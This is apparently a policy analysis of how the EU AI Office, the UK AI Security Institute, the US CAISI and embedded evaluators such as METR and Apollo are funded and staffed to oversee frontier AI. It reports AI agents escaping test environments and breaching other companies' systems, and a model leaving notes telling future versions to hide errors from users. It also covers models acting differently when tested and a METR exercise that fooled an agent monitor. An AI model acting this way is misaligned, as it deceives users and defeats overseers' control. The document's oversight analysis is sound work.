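The recipients of the safety requests replied, and in early November the office was still analysing their answers. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon the office had also written to OpenAI and Anthropic on November 6 about agents that had escaped from test environments and entered other companies' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had taken place in Europe. According to Uuk's newsletter, the Commission also asked about changes to the companies' safety practices since then and about reports that newer models are harder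 to monitor.

Virkkunen acknowledged that the companies had been filing incident reports, as the Act requires, but said the office had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. More analysts could review the reports faster, but the reports would still omit incidents that the companies hadn't noticed.

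The dates still reflect poorly on the office. METR's three-person team began its inquiry into the Hugging Face breach in late July and published its findings on August 26. The office sent its detailed questions about such incidents more than ten weeks later, if Virkkunen's date is right. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites sources who place the approach to both companies in October, which would narrow the gap by a few weeks at most. However, METR had the advantage that OpenAI invited it in, and it did not have to build a case that would survive in court.

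By December, Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. More than three months after the first requests, the office had neither opened proceedings against the companies nor fined them.

The law is also unsettled, so a lack of staff does not explain all of this. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. The models were in testing, and some lawyers argue that the Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* responds that the office won't apply the rules during tests, but that they do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU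 market. The people who spoke to Bloomberg offer another theory, that the incidents reveal a failure to assess risks during internal research. A careful regulator would want to choose between these arguments before opening its first case. It would also have reason to expect a political fight, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

The Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is a rough benchmark for the AI Office. The main duties for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months. None of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph notes that the platform team was larger and drew on long experience in competition law. If the AI Office opens its first proceedings by January, it will have kept roughly the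 same pace with fewer people.

A full model evaluation would test the office's capacity much better than these letters do. The implementing rules let the office use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings, so it could start an evaluation without them. The work would occupy engineers for weeks or months and would show whether the office could handle an evaluation while also reading incident reports.

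### How many would be enough

Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph does not give the calculation behind the recommendation, but the audit estimates collected by Stein and colleagues allow a rough check. At their lowest estimate, auditing one model takes about four full-time staff for a year, so 160 people could audit about 40 models a year. At their highest, 160 people could audit only four or five. The 36 people in the evaluation unit could audit nine models a year at the low estimate and one at the high estimate.

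A target of 160 is therefore reasonable if the office plans to evaluate frontier models routinely. It would be generous if the office evaluates a model only when a developer's answers fall short, which is the more natural reading of the Act. However, these estimates leave out incident inquiries and legal work, which would also require staff. Pour Demain campaigns for stricter enforcement, so its figure is better treated as an informed advocate's proposal than as a neutral forecast.

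Reaching 160 looks feasible on paper if both enforcement units count. If they grow to about 110 people in 2027, they would need about 50 more over the following three years. But the 110 includes everyone who works on the Omnibus and on copyright. Growing the safety unit alone to 160 would mean roughly quadrupling it.

In 2025, Transformer suggested that even 160 staff across the whole AI Office might be too few, citing Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament. The office was approaching that size by the summer of 2026. Critics could accept all the Commission's figures and still point out that about half of those staff work outside the two enforcement units.

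In November 2026, Pour Demain, The Future Society and the French AI safety group CeSIA raised a different problem in an open letter to EU leaders. Supporters included two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, the groups pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, for example about the computing power a developer used or its test results. They also urged the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

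Some claims take far more staff to verify than others. According to the estimates that Stein and colleagues collected, rerunning an automated benchmark for each of 40 releases a year would take two or three full-time staff at most, which the office could spare now. Testing the claim that a model can't help build a biological weapon, once for each of 40 releases, would take 33 full-time staff even at the lowest estimate, or nearly the whole evaluation unit. The office could reasonably check the less demanding claims for every model and reserve the more demanding tests for a few, as long as developers can't easily predict which ones it will choose.

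### How far outside experts can fill the gap

The Commission relies partly on people it doesn't employ to answer its critics. In her reply to Parliament, Virkkunen pointed to support from the EU's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic had offered access to its Mythos model. The office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser. The largest addition is the scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who advise the office and, on request, national authorities. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and its members include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI.

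The panel's sixty experts nearly match the enforcement staff in number, but they are advisers with other jobs. If each gave the panel one eight-hour day a month, they would supply 5,760 hours a year, or about four full-time equivalents. They are most useful for their rare skills, such as biology or the study of deceptive models, where the office may have only one or two people of its own. An active panel could also leave the office busier overall, because its formal warnings about systemic risks are one of the triggers for an evaluation.

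Contractors can add to the staff time available to the office. In July 2025, the office invited bids for €9 million of technical help with assessing and monitoring systemic risks, funded by the EU's Digital Europe Programme, according to Wired-Gov's *Dispatch from Brussels*. If a specialist costs €200,000 a year, a plausible figure assumed here for illustration, that would buy 45 person-years of work. Spread over three years, this would add 15 people to the roughly 40 in the safety unit. The office's own staff would still have to set the tasks, judge the results and defend them if a developer challenged them.

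The Commission can also appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. It can choose panel members directly and recruit others through an open call, keeping them on a standing list. This list could serve as the pool of experts that Stein and colleagues suggest for surges in work.

Many of the best-qualified experts already work with the developers. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contract with an AI provider during at least the previous twelve months, including providers other than the one under evaluation. It must also consider how often it has appointed the same expert before. METR and Apollo Research both have agreements with OpenAI, and METR also works inside Anthropic. The rules don't automatically exclude them, but developers can object to an expert in writing, and these ties would be obvious grounds. Applying the test strictly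 would cost the Commission some of the few people who have seen how frontier developers work from the inside, while applying it loosely would mean checking developers with the help of evaluators those developers chose.

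## The UK and US government institutes

Unlike the EU AI Office, neither the UK AI Security Institute nor CAISI, its US counterpart, has a statutory duty to receive incident reports or complaints. No law requires them to test any particular model either, so if money runs short, they can test less instead of building up a backlog.

### The UK institute's budget

The institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which in October 2025 published its research budgets to 2029/30. DSIT (2025) planned £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. The institute's website lists its funding as £66 million a year, which matches only the 2025/26 budget.

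The institute's listed budget falls 9%, from £66 million to £60 million, but DSIT says in a footnote that the money is meant "to maintain current operations". The table covers only research and development budgets, and DSIT calls its figures a guide because it may move money between years. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the government wanted the institute to do less. The footnote is stronger evidence that, in late 2025, the government did not plan to expand the institute's work.

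A flat budget also loses value each year. At 2% inflation, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy about as much as £55 million did in 2025/26, which is 16% less than the institute had that year. AI researchers' salaries may well rise faster than 2%, so the same operations would probably cost more than the plan allowed.

Meanwhile, the UK institute took on more work. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but withheld it from the public, the institute was the only government body outside the US with access for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Indian Express. The institute's red team, which simulates attacks on AI systems, took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. According to the same report, the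 institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

Besides testing, the AI Security Institute publishes a report on trends in frontier AI, maintains free testing software and has more than £15 million to grant to outside researchers. Its research covers cyber attacks, attempts by AI systems to evade control, and AI's influence on people's opinions, among other subjects. In October 2026, the government also gave it the task of helping the National Cyber Security Centre and a government department work out how to contain incidents involving AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

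The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees. If 100 people only audited models, they could complete about three to 27 full audits a year, based on the range of estimates Stein and colleagues collected for the work each audit takes. The actual number would be lower because many of the employees do research.

The plan for flat funding lasted about a year. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute in October. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the wider package to concern over recent security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. The trade association techUK notes in its *Budget Bytes* that it had asked for the increase on behalf of the industry.

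The annual increase is unclear because the Treasury did not say how many years the £120 million covers, though it specified three years for a smaller award to another institute. If the £120 million covers the three financial years from April 2027, the institute will have £100 million a year. In the last of those years, that would be worth about £92 million in 2025/26 prices, 40% more than the institute had in 2025/26. Some of the money will pay for new work, though, since the Treasury also expects the institute to develop technical standards.

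The same budget contained £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The unit could relieve the institute of incident work, but it will also need people who understand how AI agents behave, and the institute is an obvious place to recruit them.

The institute's legal status has not changed. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the government had no AI bill in September 2026, and a backbencher's bill to ban superintelligence was unlikely to pass. In October, ministers promised to amend a cybersecurity bill to cover serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained "no new regulatory power,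 no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that in November a House of Commons committee called for a new regulator, separate from the institute, with powers to pause risky training and block releases. The institute would supply technical evidence to ministers, who would decide how much risk to accept. The proposal would keep the institute's testers out of enforcement, but they would probably get more requests, because a regulator preparing a legal order would need their evidence by a deadline.

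### CAISI's budget

For fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, Congress let the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) spend "up to $10,000,000" on CAISI, which is part of NIST, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Congress also required NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on its AI work as a whole. CAISI had received $10 million in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

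CAISI has also borrowed money. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its funding for the year at about $15 million, including $5 million from a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies update their technology. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* reports that since May 2025 the fund's managers have prioritized projects that will repay in full, though they can make exceptions for urgent cybersecurity and technology needs. If CAISI has to repay the whole loan, it will owe as much as Congress gives it in a year.

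For fiscal 2027, the White House asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) doesn't explain why the $11 million figure is $1 million above the limit Congress had set. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

The House appropriators' version of the spending bill gave the laboratories slightly less, $725.4 million. Gates and Szakal list no separate House figure for CAISI, so the total doesn't show whether the House accepted the increase. CAISI could get its $28 million only if other NIST laboratory work shrank further.

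Congress has not yet passed a full budget for 2027. In early September, the president signed a stopgap law that keeps agencies at 2026 funding levels through December 11 (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still releasing spending bills on November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year.

In late November, the White House sent Congress a list of programmes it wanted to get more money under the next stopgap funding bill. Rosenberg's *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding* (2026) gives examples including missile defence, submarines and a return to the moon, but not CAISI. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that the White House wants the stopgap to last until March 31.

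If Congress agrees and makes no exception for CAISI, the centre will get about $5 million for the first half of the fiscal year, at the old rate. Even if Congress then approved the full $28 million for the year, CAISI would have six months to spend the other $23 million, more than four times as much as in the first half. It would struggle to hire that quickly, and it couldn't promise new staff that the money would continue.

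### Proposals to enlarge CAISI

Congress usually authorizes a programme and funds it in separate laws. The authorization establishes the programme and may set a spending level, but the programme gets no money until Congress also appropriates it. Most of the larger figures for CAISI are proposed authorizations.

| Proposal or decision | Amount per year | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
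| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | Up to $10 million | In force; the stopgap continues it |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million, 2027–2032 | Approved by a House committee in June |
| White House request for 2027 | $28 million | Not enacted |
| Amendment by Jay Obernolte | $100 million | Withdrawn |

The AI Security and Innovation Act would establish CAISI in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously. The bill would authorize $20 million, less than the White House requested. According to Transformer's sources, House rules kept it from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriators.

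Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsors the bill, called $20 million "insufficient" for the responsibilities CAISI would have and proposed $100 million. At a hearing in July, he said that its work matters more as models improve, and cited OpenAI's loss of control over the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But he conceded that nobody could yet say exactly how much CAISI needs, so his figure is an informed guess rather than the result of a staffing calculation.

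Obernolte's proposed budget is still a plausible size for a national testing body. The UK institute's original £60 million a year is about $80 million at the exchange rate in the New York Times report. If the extra £120 million covers three years, the UK will spend about $133 million a year, a third more than Obernolte proposed.

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science adviser, supported an increase at the same hearing without naming an amount. He said CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" because it competes with private employers for people who can test models. He wants experts to serve "tours of duty", or temporary stints in government. The House bill would cap the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap, then withdrew that amendment too.

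Other proposals would change CAISI's role. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have drafted a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, which would authorize $100 million, move CAISI out of NIST and have it license private auditors. Some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, which has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. In the Senate, the bipartisan Future of AI Innovation Act would also establish CAISI in law. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* lists further duties the bill would give NIST, including standards for watermarking AI-generated content and safeguards against AI-assisted chemical and biological threats. If CAISI did this work without more staff, it would have less time to test models.

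### CAISI's tasks and staff

CAISI's existing role, its 2026 appropriation and the White House's budget request together give it at least seven tasks:

| Task | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Run voluntary testing agreements with developers | Existing role |
| Coordinate federal agencies on AI risks | Existing role, though Transformer calls it theoretical |
| Test commercial models for cyber, chemical and biological threats | Existing role; budget request |
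| Test Chinese and other foreign models | Existing role; budget request |
| Assess the state of AI progress | Budget request |
| Develop AI standards | 2026 appropriation |
| Carry out AI research | 2026 appropriation; budget request |

Under the budget request, CAISI would also promote the adoption of American AI abroad, which is more a trade policy goal than a testing task. A body that has to promote an industry's products while looking for their flaws may find it awkward to publish those flaws.

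Transformer reports that the UK institute has more than three times CAISI's staff, which suggests that CAISI has around 30 people, or about four for each of its seven tasks. If all 30 worked on audits and neglected the other six tasks, they could complete eight audits a year at Stein and colleagues' lowest estimate and fewer than one at the highest.

Transformer also puts the UK institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's. The UK institute therefore has more money per employee as well as more employees, and can spend more on grants and outside help.

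### What the institutes gain and lose

The UK institute's budget is more secure on paper than CAISI's, because the UK government plans it years ahead while Congress decides CAISI's each year. Longer plans make it easier to start three-year research projects. But the UK institute's £60 million a year is not guaranteed, because DSIT reserves the right to move money away from programmes that underperform.

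The UK added £120 million within a year of publishing its multi-year plan, while Congress gave CAISI the same $10 million three years running, even though annual budgets should let a legislature respond quickly when the work grows. Political priorities probably explain this difference more than the length of the budget cycle does. Still, if Congress had agreed to a multi-year plan, CAISI would have started with more money.

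Having no power to compel a developer has some advantages. The UK institute's testers can tell a company what they found without preparing a legal case. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, says companies try to fix the problems and report back. A developer may also give more access to testers who can't fine it, although it can withdraw that access at any time.

Access can also end for reasons unrelated to the developer. During 2026, the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the US from major American models. By October 12, the UK institute had resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. During the block, a larger budget would not have given the institute access to those models. A British law requiring access wouldn't necessarily have helped either, since an American company can't easily obey conflicting orders from two governments.

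CAISI is closer to the developers but has less control over its own work. In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new head, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the government restricted them, but that its findings had little influence on the decision. In November, CAISI still had no permanent leader and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

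More money would let CAISI run more tests, but it wouldn't make officials read the results or let the public see them. A statute would make CAISI harder for a later administration to abolish. Obernolte made that argument in MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, calling it "unhealthy" for each administration to create a new agency. But the House bill would mostly let CAISI continue what it already does, and it wouldn't force developers to submit models.

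### What goes untested

Suppose half of CAISI's roughly 30 staff audited models full time, and developers released 40 models a year, as in the earlier invented example. At the lowest estimate, the 15 auditors would complete four full audits, and the other 36 models would get a quick benchmark run at best.

A body in this position will choose the most capable models from the largest companies. It will tend to skip minor updates, models from smaller developers, and follow-up tests to check that a company has fixed an earlier flaw. It may also drop whole subjects for which it lacks a specialist. Each of these choices is reasonable, but government testers may never contact a developer whose model they don't prioritize.

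The institutes are even more likely to miss models that are still in training or used only inside the company. The Commons committee listed ten gaps in UK safeguards, including weak controls on training and internal use and the lack of legal powers to access models. An institute can ask to see a model before the company has decided to sell it, but the company can refuse.

Outsiders can't easily tell why an institute's findings are missing from a developer's safety documents. Transformer notes that the documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute but none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found nothing, or may have given its results only to officials. It may also not have looked, though this is unlikely for Mythos and Fable, which it apparently tested. Each institute could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing a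 list of the models it tested, those it declined to test and those a developer refused to provide, even if the results stayed secret.

### The case for keeping them small

The best argument for keeping CAISI small is that the money could otherwise pay for NIST's other laboratory work, which includes quantum technology, biotechnology and the measurement services that other industries use. In the House version of the 2027 budget, $100 million for CAISI would be nearly 14% of all NIST laboratory funding, which was already falling by about $119 million that year. Members of Congress who doubt that CAISI could spend $100 million well have a good reason to wait for a staffing plan, especially since the sponsor of the increase admits he doesn't know the right amount.

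The institutes may also duplicate work done elsewhere. Developers test their own models and have given METR, Apollo Research and others access that the institutes may not have. The UK institute and CAISI have also agreed to share research and testing, so one could in principle rely on the other. But the companies choose their private evaluators, and the American block showed how quickly a government can interrupt cooperation between countries. Repeating some tests is useful for the most dangerous capabilities, since a second team may find what the first missed. It is harder to justify spending public money to rerun a standard benchmark that several private groups have already run.

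A small institute could instead limit itself to work that only a government does well. In January 2026, Kratsios wanted CAISI to concentrate on standards, NIST's traditional strength. That would require far fewer testers than Obernolte's plan. The White House's budget request puts more weight on national security, including cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, and Chinese models. The UK institute already works with British security agencies, which can tell its testers about threats that private evaluators may never hear about.

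Either limit would bring CAISI's mandate closer to what its staff can handle. But if CAISI worked mainly on standards, it would leave most testing to the companies and the evaluators they choose. If it worked mainly on weapons and foreign models, it might have too few people to study why an American company's agents break out of a test, the example Obernolte used to argue for a larger budget.

Some of the industry that CAISI tests supports more funding for it. In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation sent House appropriators a letter asking for more money for NIST and CAISI. Its signatories include the software company Workday, a software trade association, universities and AI safety groups (ARI, 2026). Software companies stand to gain from government tests that make customers trust AI products, so their support is better evidence that such testing has commercial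 value than that CAISI needs any particular budget.

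## Evaluators working inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer, with access to its internal systems and staff. They can examine some of what the government institutes have no power to demand, such as models in training and records of how a company uses its own models. The arrangement is new, and until 2026 outside evaluators worked mostly on models that were close to release. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* dates the company's support for such tests to the launch of GPT-4. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, and called its work on them informal pilots.

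### From pledges to signed agreements

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI models more slowly. Embedded evaluators were the first step in his plan, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would bring them in too.

Later that month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, and there may be too few evaluators for every signatory to copy Anthropic. Placing six evaluators at each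 of the five signatories other than Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, would take 30 people. METR lists 25 technical staff on its website, not counting its leadership, and they also have other work.

Anthropic announced METR's six-person team on October 15, and OpenAI signed agreements with its four assessors on November 16. OpenAI linked the agreements to the accord but didn't mention Altman's promise, and Zvi takes the omission as a sign that the company is backing away from the promise. He still welcomes the agreements because nobody was forcing OpenAI to sign them.

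### What each agreement covers

Reuters and *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) describe the terms at Anthropic. ITPro and *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) describe the terms at OpenAI. A dash in the table marks a detail missing from the press reports.

| Evaluator and host | People | Duration | Scope | Who pays | What is left out |
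|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 6 | — | Risks, incidents and company practices | METR, from donations | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | — | — | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Probably SecureBio | Subjects outside that chapter |
| Faculty, part of Accenture, at Anthropic | — | — | Model evaluations, simulated attacks, tests of whether models behave as intended | Anthropic | — |
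| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | Four claims about models working against their developer | — | Other models and periods; staff OpenAI has not approved |
| METR at OpenAI | — | — | Misbehaviour in one large training run; a second test of monitoring is planned | METR, from donations | Other training runs |
| Transluce at OpenAI | — | — | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | — | Models, documents and researchers OpenAI has not approved |
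| Goodfire at OpenAI | — | — | Analysis of models' inner workings during training | — | — |

An outsider can estimate staff hours only for Apollo's arrangement, because no other row has both a headcount and a duration. SecureBio's entry under "who pays" is a guess based on Anthropic's discussions with nonprofits about pilots the nonprofits would fund themselves.

The two METR arrangements differ mainly in breadth. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. At OpenAI, the first phase covers the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. METR can sample saved versions of the model, its attempts at tasks, and the monitoring records from that run. Within those limits, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments.

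In October, METR had proposed a broader assessment of the worst that a developer's AI agents could plausibly do, ideally with the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive". A small team can more realistically assess a single training run than a whole company, but a problem that began in another run would be outside the scope.

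Some of the terms also affect how much the teams can do in the hours they have. METR's group at Anthropic must work in isolation, and even METR researchers who collaborate with the company on other projects can't see the group's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also prevents METR from lending the group a few colleagues for a busy month. The group's six members therefore have less backup during a surge of incidents than six members of a larger, open team would.

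At OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An engineer might explain in ten minutes why a training problem arose, and Apollo might then spend days finding the records to prove it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which gives the company a reason to cooperate, but Apollo still loses time. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can suggest employees to speak to, though OpenAI chooses which to authorize.

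### Who pays the evaluators

Donations provide most of METR's funding. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million for METR, its share of a $38 million project with the research institute RAND to build tests for dangerous capabilities. In August 2026, METR reported $71 million in commitments, more than four times as much, which donors may pay over several years. It plans to spend the money on work including risk assessments, incident investigations, tests of monitoring systems, and research into how far AI is speeding up its own development.

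Even so, the embedded team should be affordable. Assuming each assessor costs $500,000 a year including overheads, which allows for the high pay in AI, a team of six would cost $3 million a year. The $71 million would pay for more than 20 such teams for a year if METR spent it on nothing else. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, an earlier appeal for donations to METR, Barnes said that its research depended above all on hiring more people, and that fundraising partly limited hiring because AI companies' pay was rising so fast. The new commitments have eased the fundraising problem, but AI companies can still offer more.

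METR's donors include foundations, pooled funds, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute. The EU AI Office also pays METR under a contract. If either public body cut its budget, METR could lose income at the same time as that body lost capacity.

METR refuses company money but makes a large exception for computing. It took no payment for the Hugging Face inquiry but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The three investigators worked at most 480 hours, which would cost about $170,000 at the rate assumed above. On those figures, OpenAI, the company under investigation, supplied more than two-thirds of the inquiry's resources.

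An evaluator can turn down a fee much more easily than it can turn down free computing. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* (Chen, Rabanser and colleagues) reports that testing several agents on one cybersecurity benchmark cost tens of thousands of dollars in model use alone. Setting up and maintaining the test environment costs extra. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI also supplies the computing power and tools for Apollo's tests. A company that wanted to weaken an inquiry could reduce this allowance without changing the evaluator's formal independence. During the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI instead raised the team's usage limit.

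Anthropic, by contrast, will directly pay the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will do the evaluation work. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, but this covers much more than the evaluation. A fee can grow with the work, whereas METR's donors decide how much to give without knowing how many incidents there will be.

The arrangement with Accenture fits awkwardly with Anthropic's requirements for embedded evaluators. According to Clubic, the company wants them to have technical expertise, freedom to publish, access that extends to training and safeguards, and independence, with no shares in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, which they announced in December 2025. A consulting firm as large as Accenture may not depend on one client's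 evaluation fee, but it could lose the joint business if the relationship soured. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic accepts that the standards for funding evaluators are unsettled.

Less is known about OpenAI's commercial arrangements. Apollo Research bars staff with a financial interest in an organization from working on its evaluation, but Apollo as a whole might still suffer if OpenAI declined to renew the pilot. Press reports of the pilot don't say who is paying for it.

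Goodfire looks the least like an overseer. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. Zvi thinks this resembles contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A sale would have strengthened OpenAI's safety team but left the company with one fewer outside assessor.

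### Donors with a stake in the companies

Critics also worry about where the donations come from. A donor who owns shares in Anthropic could lose money if METR published something alarming, and METR might hesitate to upset a donor it hoped would give again. Barnes's appeal said METR was open to donations from AI company employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as they supplied less than half of its funding. METR now refuses such donations.

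The new rule, as METR states it on its website, mentions employees but not investors or former employees who kept their shares. METR names many of its donors but doesn't list their investments. METR could answer much of this criticism by publishing the proportion of its income that comes from people with substantial holdings in the companies it assesses. A few shares in an index fund shouldn't count, because that would exclude almost every potential donor.

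Family ties can create similar conflicts. METR's 2024 website profile, *Holden Karnofsky*, disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. The profile predates the embedded team by two years and does not identify who now supervises that team. It does show how small the field is, and why excluding everyone with a connection to a developer would leave fewer qualified people.

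These concerns are reasonable, but METR's published work gives little sign that donors have softened it. In a May review, METR found that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion. In a later report, based on deep access to Anthropic, METR concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The later report is weaker evidence of independence because Anthropic had been saying much the same thing, as Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

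### What six people can check in four months

Apollo's pilot is the best test of what a small team can do because its task is specific. OpenAI says the assessments complement its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. Apollo uses evidence from training, testing and internal use to check four claims that might support such an argument. "Subversion" here means secretly working against the developer's intentions, for instance by weakening the controls on a future model.

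| Claim | What would disprove it | What it would take to support it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training did not encourage subversion | A training task that rewarded it | A review of the tasks and a large sample of the model's attempts |
| 2. Strong tests do not provoke subversion | A test that does | Many kinds of test, including some the model doesn't recognize as tests |
| 3. Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | One confirmed attempt | Nearly complete records, and a reliable way to search them |
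| 4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Subversion with reasoning that monitors miss | Repeated attempts to fool the monitors across many kinds of task |

As calculated earlier, six people working full time for four months supply about 2,800 productive hours, or 700 for each claim. If they need the first month to learn OpenAI's systems, they have 2,100 hours left, or 525 per claim, for testing and for writing two reports.

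The first claim involves the most reading. OpenAI will let Apollo see relevant code and data, the model's attempts at training tasks, the rewards it received and, where available, its reasoning. It will also let Apollo question versions of the model saved partway through training. Suppose the team spends 350 hours reading randomly chosen attempts and needs half an hour for each. It can read 700. If it finds no rewarded subversion, a standard statistical rule gives an upper limit on how common the problem could be, with 95% confidence:

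maximum rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of attempts read

For 700 attempts, the limit is about 0.43%. If the training run contained ten million attempts, up to 43,000 of them could still have rewarded subversion. The calculation also assumes that the readers recognize every case they see.

Apollo can do much better than this by reading selectively. One badly designed task may affect thousands of attempts, so inspecting the tasks is more efficient than sampling attempts at random. The team can also use AI to search for suspicious cases, although this proved unreliable in the Hugging Face inquiry. Chen and colleagues add that such tools need evaluation too, which takes more of the team's time.

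Checking the second claim takes less reading but more ingenuity. Apollo and OpenAI have found that models may behave differently when they know they are being tested, so a model that passes a hundred obvious tests might still misbehave in ordinary work. The experts whom Stein and colleagues consulted thought it would take 10 to 100 people one month to draw out dangerous tendencies in a high-risk model. An equal share of Apollo's time would provide six people for a month to check this claim.

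For the third claim, Apollo depends heavily on what OpenAI recorded. The company will provide its monitoring systems and examples of behaviour they flagged, but behaviour that evaded the monitors wouldn't be among those examples. OpenAI has reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Apollo might find more cases like this by searching records that the monitors didn't flag, but it can't do so for models or periods that the agreement excludes.

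The fourth claim is the one a small team is most likely to disprove. In March 2026, METR published a test in which one of its staff spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents. According to METR, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they can with a model that reasons in words. METR concluded that the same attack would be very hard for current models.

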